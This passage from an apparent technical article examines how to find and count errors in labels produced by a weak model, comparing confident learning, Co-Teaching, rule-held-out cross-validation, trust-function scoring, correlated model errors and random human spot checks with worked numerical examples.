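| Source of the label errors | Labels wrong | Dependence on the example | Ordinary training | Co-Teaching |
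|---|---|---|---|---|
| PL-IDN | 47.8% | 0.152 | 63.3% | 65.8% |
| Low contrast | 47.3% | 0.140 | 59.1% | 42.8% |
| Grainy noise | 49.2% | 0.171 | 60.6% | 44.9% |
| Pixelation | 58.2% | 0.219 | 46.5% | 27.1% |

Co-Teaching helped slightly on the older benchmark but did serious harm on the new one, even at nearly the same error rate. There, the wrong labels were as easy to fit as the right ones, so a low loss no longer indicated a correct label. But when 10% to 20% of the labels were wrong, the two benchmarks gave similar results, with Co-Teaching 82% to 87% accurate on both.

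The researchers connect the failures to "attractor classes". With grainy noise, the models labelled so many other things "frog" that the frog class's share of the labels rose by 22 percentage points, and only 24% of the images labelled "frog" were frogs. This is partly a class-level pattern, which a noise transition matrix can represent, so the failures aren't entirely due to the labels' dependence on the individual image. The low-contrast labels depended slightly less on the image than PL-IDN's did.

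Islam and colleagues didn't test confident learning, but its ranking relies on evidence similar to Co-Teaching's, so it could well have trouble with the same labels. Because several models took turns labeling the images, similar images could get different labels. A single weak model would label similar images more consistently, which would make its errors harder to find.

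## Can the method be changed to find a weak model's errors?

Confident learning misses a weak model's repeated errors because the auditing model learns them too. A different auditing model might not learn them, and a different way of splitting the data could keep them out of the training data. The method could also let the error rate vary with the input or use some correct labels. Each of these changes needs an assumption that the original method doesn't make. No published test seems to apply confident learning itself to labels from weak-to-strong experiments, so most of the evidence comes from related methods and other kinds of labels.

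### Using the weak model's own probabilities

Using the weak model to audit its own labels takes the least additional compute, because it already gave every class a probability when it produced them. But each label is the weak model's top prediction. With two classes, every given label therefore has a self-confidence of at least one half, so both thresholds are at least one half and no example can pass the threshold for the other class. The estimated error rate is 0%, however many labels are wrong. With more classes, an example may occasionally pass only another class's threshold, but Cleanlab never flags a label that matches the top prediction.

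The weak model's average confidence could still give a count of the errors. If labels with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and so on at every level, then the error rate is one minus the average confidence. Language models are often not that well calibrated. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (Hao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy for a small Llama model on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The gap was 18 percentage points, and 9 points after the confidence was adjusted using other questions with known answers. So the adjustment needs correct labels, and the count could still be quite wrong afterward.

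Guo and Yang (2024), in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*, measured the reliability of a weak model's answers without using correct labels. They asked the model each question several times, reordering the answer options or rewording the question, and kept the half of the questions with the most consistent answers. With equal amounts of training data, this improved a stronger student's accuracy in 14 of 16 tests. Accuracy rose by 8 to 20 points in the four tests on a set of ethical judgements, but by more than 2.3 points in only one of the other 12. The method cannot detect mistakes that the weak model makes consistently.

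### Training a strong model on the weak labels

The usual way to apply confident learning here is to cross-validate a strong pretrained model on the weak model's labels, which works only if the strong model doesn't copy the weak model's errors. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), which introduced this kind of experiment, trained models from the GPT-4 family on labels from smaller ones. The strong models' agreement with these labels was often noticeably higher than the labels' accuracy, so they must have copied some errors. For example, if 80% of the labels are correct and a strong model agrees with 90% of all the labels, it has copied at least half of the wrong ones, even if it agrees with every correct one.

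Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to fit them. Students copied even fewer when the training objective rewarded them for confidence in their own predictions, even when those contradicted the weak labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this change raised the median share of the performance gap recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, where 0% is the supervisor's accuracy and 100% is the accuracy of a student trained on correct labels. A student trained this way might suit confident learning, which in case 2 counted errors only when the predicted probability of the true class was at least 0.83, but nobody seems to have tried it.

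On another task, predicting which chatbot response people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data.

According to *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024), a student corrects its teacher when it can't fit the teacher's mistakes without making additional errors. That condition is plausible for scattered mistakes, but less so for mistakes on a recognisable group such as the sarcastic reviews.

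### Using a model that never saw the labels

A strong model that never trained on the weak labels can't have learned their mistakes from them, so confident learning can use its probabilities directly.

Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, used language models this way to look for errors in four existing datasets. Each example pairs a source text with a second text, and the label records whether the two are factually consistent. The researchers gave four versions of the question to each of four models, including GPT-4 and PaLM 2, and averaged the resulting probabilities. They used only the top prediction and its confidence, without class thresholds. Two of the researchers then judged the disputed examples without seeing the original labels or the models' answers.

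In samples of 160 from each dataset, the models disagreed with 17.5% to 39.4% of the labels, and the experts found 6.2% to 21.2% of the labels wrong, so fewer than half of the disagreements were real errors. When the models' confidence was above 95%, more than two-thirds of the disagreements were real errors. But the researchers treated the original label as right whenever the models agreed with it, so the study couldn't measure how many errors the models shared with the original annotators.

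Later studies have compared more models and labels. Hao and colleagues flagged ImageNet labels when two accurate classifiers both confidently predicted something else. Annotators confirmed 66.5% of the 994 flags that only this method raised, and 53.7% of the 82 that only confident learning raised. But both classifiers had learned from ImageNet's own training labels, so they could share its labelling conventions. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used the pattern of 114 models' answers to find suspicious labels in seven benchmarks. Of the 200 most suspicious, 95% were wrong.

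Using models to count label errors is less reliable than this precision suggests. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), model judges' estimates of the share of mislabelled images in ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of difficult images, ranged from 37% to 58%. The estimate from human labels was 36%.

Most of those labels came from people or fixed rules. The closest example to a weak model's labels is a medical benchmark whose creators used a language model to help write the answers. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) ran five copies of a language-model auditor on the benchmark's 1,047 test questions, and they flagged 279 answers. Physicians agreed in all seven cases they reviewed, but with so few cases, the result is compatible with a true agreement rate as low as about 60%.

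### Mistakes that both models make

An independent auditing model can still make the same mistakes as the weak one. If it also classifies sarcastic praise as positive, it will agree with the wrong labels even though it was never trained on them. In a task with two classes, the audit misses every example that both models get wrong, because there is only one possible wrong label.

Suppose a weak model labels 1,000 examples and gets 200 wrong, and the auditing model gets 100 wrong. What a comparison of their answers finds depends on how many mistakes they share:

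| Mistakes in common | Disagreements | Wrong labels found | Correct labels flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 200 | 100 |
| 20 (independent mistakes) | 260 | 180 | 80 |
| 50 | 200 | 150 | 50 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The number of disagreements equals the number of errors only in the third row. The last row is the most misleading, because a reviewer who checks only the flagged labels will find every flag correct and won't see that half of the errors were never flagged.

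Language models make the same mistakes more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even if they came from different companies. When one model judged the others, it consistently overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself. A strong model auditing a weak one is in the same position as that judge.

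*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as they become more capable. In its weak-to-strong experiments, student models gained more when they differed more from their supervisors. It may therefore be as important to choose an auditor that differs from the weak model as to choose an accurate one.

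Adding models doesn't necessarily help find a weak model's errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of 15 models was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

There is also a practical objection. A model that knows the answers well enough to check weak labels could probably write better ones itself.

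### Hiding a whole rule from the auditing model

If the source of a repeated error is known, cross-validation can hold it out. *ULF* (Sedova and Roth, 2022) uses datasets labelled by simple rules. One rule marks a YouTube comment as spam if it contains the word "my". This catches people advertising "my channel", but it also wrongly marks a comment about the writer's daughter. With random folds, the models train on other comments containing "my" and learn the rule along with its mistakes.

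Their weakly supervised version of Cleanlab hides the rule:

1. Split the rules, rather than the examples, into k groups.
2. For each group, train a model on the examples that none of its rules match.
3. Use that model to predict the examples that at least one of its rules matches.
4. Calculate the class thresholds and the confident joint as usual, then prune by noise rate.

The model that judges the daughter comment has then seen no comment containing "my".

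ULF itself goes further and corrects the rules. It counts how many examples matching each rule pass the threshold for each class, then rescales the counts into a table Q. The original table, T, assigns each rule to one class. ULF mixes the two:

T* = p × Q + (1 − p) × T,

where p is a setting between 0 and 1. Suppose 60% of the counted comments matching "my" look like spam, and p is 0.5. The rule's vote changes from 1 for spam to 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.8 for spam and 0.2 for not spam. Adding the corrected votes of all the rules that match a comment gives its new label.

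Sedova and Roth tried three ways of making the folds: random, by rule and by signature. An example's signature is the full set of rules that match it. They trained a simple text classifier on the cleaned labels and tested it on four datasets. The scores are accuracy for YouTube and TREC, and F1 for Spouse and SMS:

| Method and folds | YouTube | Spouse | TREC | SMS | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
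| Majority vote of the rules, no cleaning | 90.7 | 24.0 | 57.6 | 90.8 | 65.8 |
| Cleanlab, random | 86.9 | 44.4 | 55.8 | 86.0 | 68.3 |
| Cleanlab, by rule | 87.2 | 44.4 | 58.9 | 86.6 | 69.3 |
| Cleanlab, by signature | 88.3 | 44.6 | 56.4 | 85.1 | 68.6 |
| ULF, random | 92.8 | 44.8 | 58.0 | 85.7 | 70.3 |
| ULF, by rule | 90.8 | 44.0 | 55.5 | 70.0 | 65.1 |
| ULF, by signature | 94.6 | 49.8 | 58.2 | 88.6 | 72.8 |

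Hiding whole rules improved Cleanlab's average score by one point, and nearly all of that gain came from TREC. For ULF it was the worst choice, five points below random folds. Sedova and Roth suggest that this is because many examples match several rules, so the method re-estimates them several times. Signatures avoid that, but they don't fully hide a rule. A comment matching "my" and "subscribe" has a different signature from one matching only "my", so one can be in the training data while the other is held out. The best result in the table is therefore weak evidence that hiding the source of an error helps.

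The experiments also needed some correct labels, because they used validation data to choose settings such as p. Sedova and Roth warn that the approach may fail if most of the rules are highly unreliable.

A single neural network has no list of rules to hold out. If several prompts or several weak models produced the labels, each could be treated as a rule. Otherwise, the closest substitute might be to group similar inputs and hold out one group at a time. CrossWeigh, an older method for finding errors in labelled names, does something similar by removing any example that mentions a held-out name from the training data.

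All the sarcastic film reviews would have to end up in the same group. The auditing model would then train only on sincere reviews and couldn't copy the wrong labels. It might still call sarcastic praise positive, because positive words usually indicate a positive review. It would also be less accurate on any unfamiliar group, including groups with correct labels, so false alarms would probably increase. There seems to be no published test of this on a weak model's labels.

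### Letting the error rate depend on the input

A more direct fix is to drop the class-conditional assumption and give every input its own error rates. With two classes, each input then has three unknowns (two error rates and the true-class probability), but even a perfect auditing model gives only one number to estimate them from. Assuming that similar inputs have similar error rates doesn't solve this, because the sarcastic reviews in case 2 all share one error rate and still look correctly labelled. Repeated answers from one weak model don't help either, because they aren't independent. The remaining option is to get correct labels for at least some examples.

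*Trust Functions* takes this approach by training a small neural network to predict whether each of the weak model's answers is right. The network's input is the weak model's hidden state at the end of the answer, which is the set of internal numbers the model uses to produce its output. For general knowledge, the researchers trained the network on MMLU questions with known answers, then applied it to weak labels for five other question sets. So the method needed correct labels, but not for the questions whose weak labels it evaluated.

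They kept the weak labels with the highest scores and trained stronger students on them. These are some of the results, with the same number of training examples in each row:

| Task | Weak model | Student | Random weak labels | Most trusted weak labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-14B | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| Mathematics | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | 26.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% |
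| Chess puzzles | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-14B | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% |
| Chess puzzles | OLMo2-1B | OLMo2-13B | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% |

In the first three rows, the trusted labels did nearly as well as correct ones, or better, possibly because the method also favours easier examples. In the last row, most of the gap remained. The comparison methods included the weak model's own confidence, agreement between two weak models and separate reward models, but not confident learning.

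Averaging the scores over all the labels could also give an estimate of how many are wrong. The error in that estimate can't be larger than the average gap between score and accuracy, which was about 3 percentage points for general knowledge, 2 for chess, and 11 to 14 for mathematics. This approach assumes that hidden states indicate mistakes in the same way on both sets of questions. That held reasonably well between question sets of the same type, but the predictions got worse when the type of task changed.

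### Checking a random sample by hand

The simplest way to count the errors is to check some labels chosen at random. If 20% of 300 checked labels are wrong, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.20 × 0.80 / 300) = 0.045,

or 4.5 percentage points, giving a range of about 15.5% to 24.5%. The margin is nearly the same for ten thousand labels as for ten million. Halving it takes four times as many checks, or 1,200.

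The sample works equally well whatever pattern the errors follow. In the three invented datasets with a 20% error rate, confident learning estimated 20%, 0% and 5%. A sample of 300 would have the same margin of error, or a smaller one, in all three. For the scanned documents in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, checking 300 documents would typically give a range of about 8% to 15% around the true error rate of 11.8%. Confident learning's eleven estimates ran from 2.0% to 6.0%, all below that range.

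Confident learning can still be more accurate than a sample when mistakes are scattered. On one set of human labels for CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues found that its estimate was 2.1 points too low, while a sample of 300 would have a margin of error of 4.2 points. But only the sample comes with a known margin of error.

However, checking a sample of 300 from 10,000 labels would find only about 60 of the 2,000 wrong ones. Splitting the checks between flagged and unflagged labels, as the expert review of ImageNet did, is more useful. Suppose confident learning flags 500 of the 10,000 labels. A reviewer checks 100 of these and finds 90 wrong, then checks 200 of the others and finds 32 wrong. These results suggest that there are 450 errors among the flagged labels and 1,520 among the rest, for a total error rate of 19.7%, and that the method found only 23% of the errors.

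*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) combines confidence scores with random spot checks for labels that arrive continuously. The method sends a human every label below a confidence threshold, along with a small random share of the labels above it, say 5%. Each error found by a spot check counts about 20 times when the method adjusts the threshold, because it stands for others that nobody checked. If there are enough errors in total, the share of errors that escape checking is guaranteed to settle near a chosen target, however poor the confidence scores are. Poor scores mean that people have to check more labels. If the scores contain no information, catching 90% of the errors requires checking about 90% of the labels.

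### When people can't judge the answers

All these calculations assume that the checker is right, which can be far from true. Nahum and colleagues found that three crowd workers judging the same text had a Fleiss's kappa of 0.07, meaning their agreement was hardly better than chance. The study's two experts began at 0.49 and reached 0.85 after discussing their disagreements.

If a checker misjudges 10% of labels at random, a true error rate of 20% will look like 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 26%. Forman's correction for an imperfect classifier recovers the true rate, (0.26 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 20%, but it requires the checker's error rates, and measuring those requires examples with known answers.

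Random mistakes are easier to handle than mistakes the checkers share with the weak model. If the checkers also misread the sarcastic reviews, they will confirm the wrong labels, and a larger sample will only make the wrong estimate look more precise. This is a real possibility when people supervise systems more capable than themselves.

Some tasks can be checked without human judgement, for example by running a program or using a chess engine. For others, the remaining option is to measure errors on easier questions and assume that the results carry over to harder ones, which is risky. In its mathematics test, *Trust Functions* trained the scoring network on problems with known answers and used it to select weak labels for a harder set. Only 69% of the selected labels were right, compared with 98% for general knowledge.
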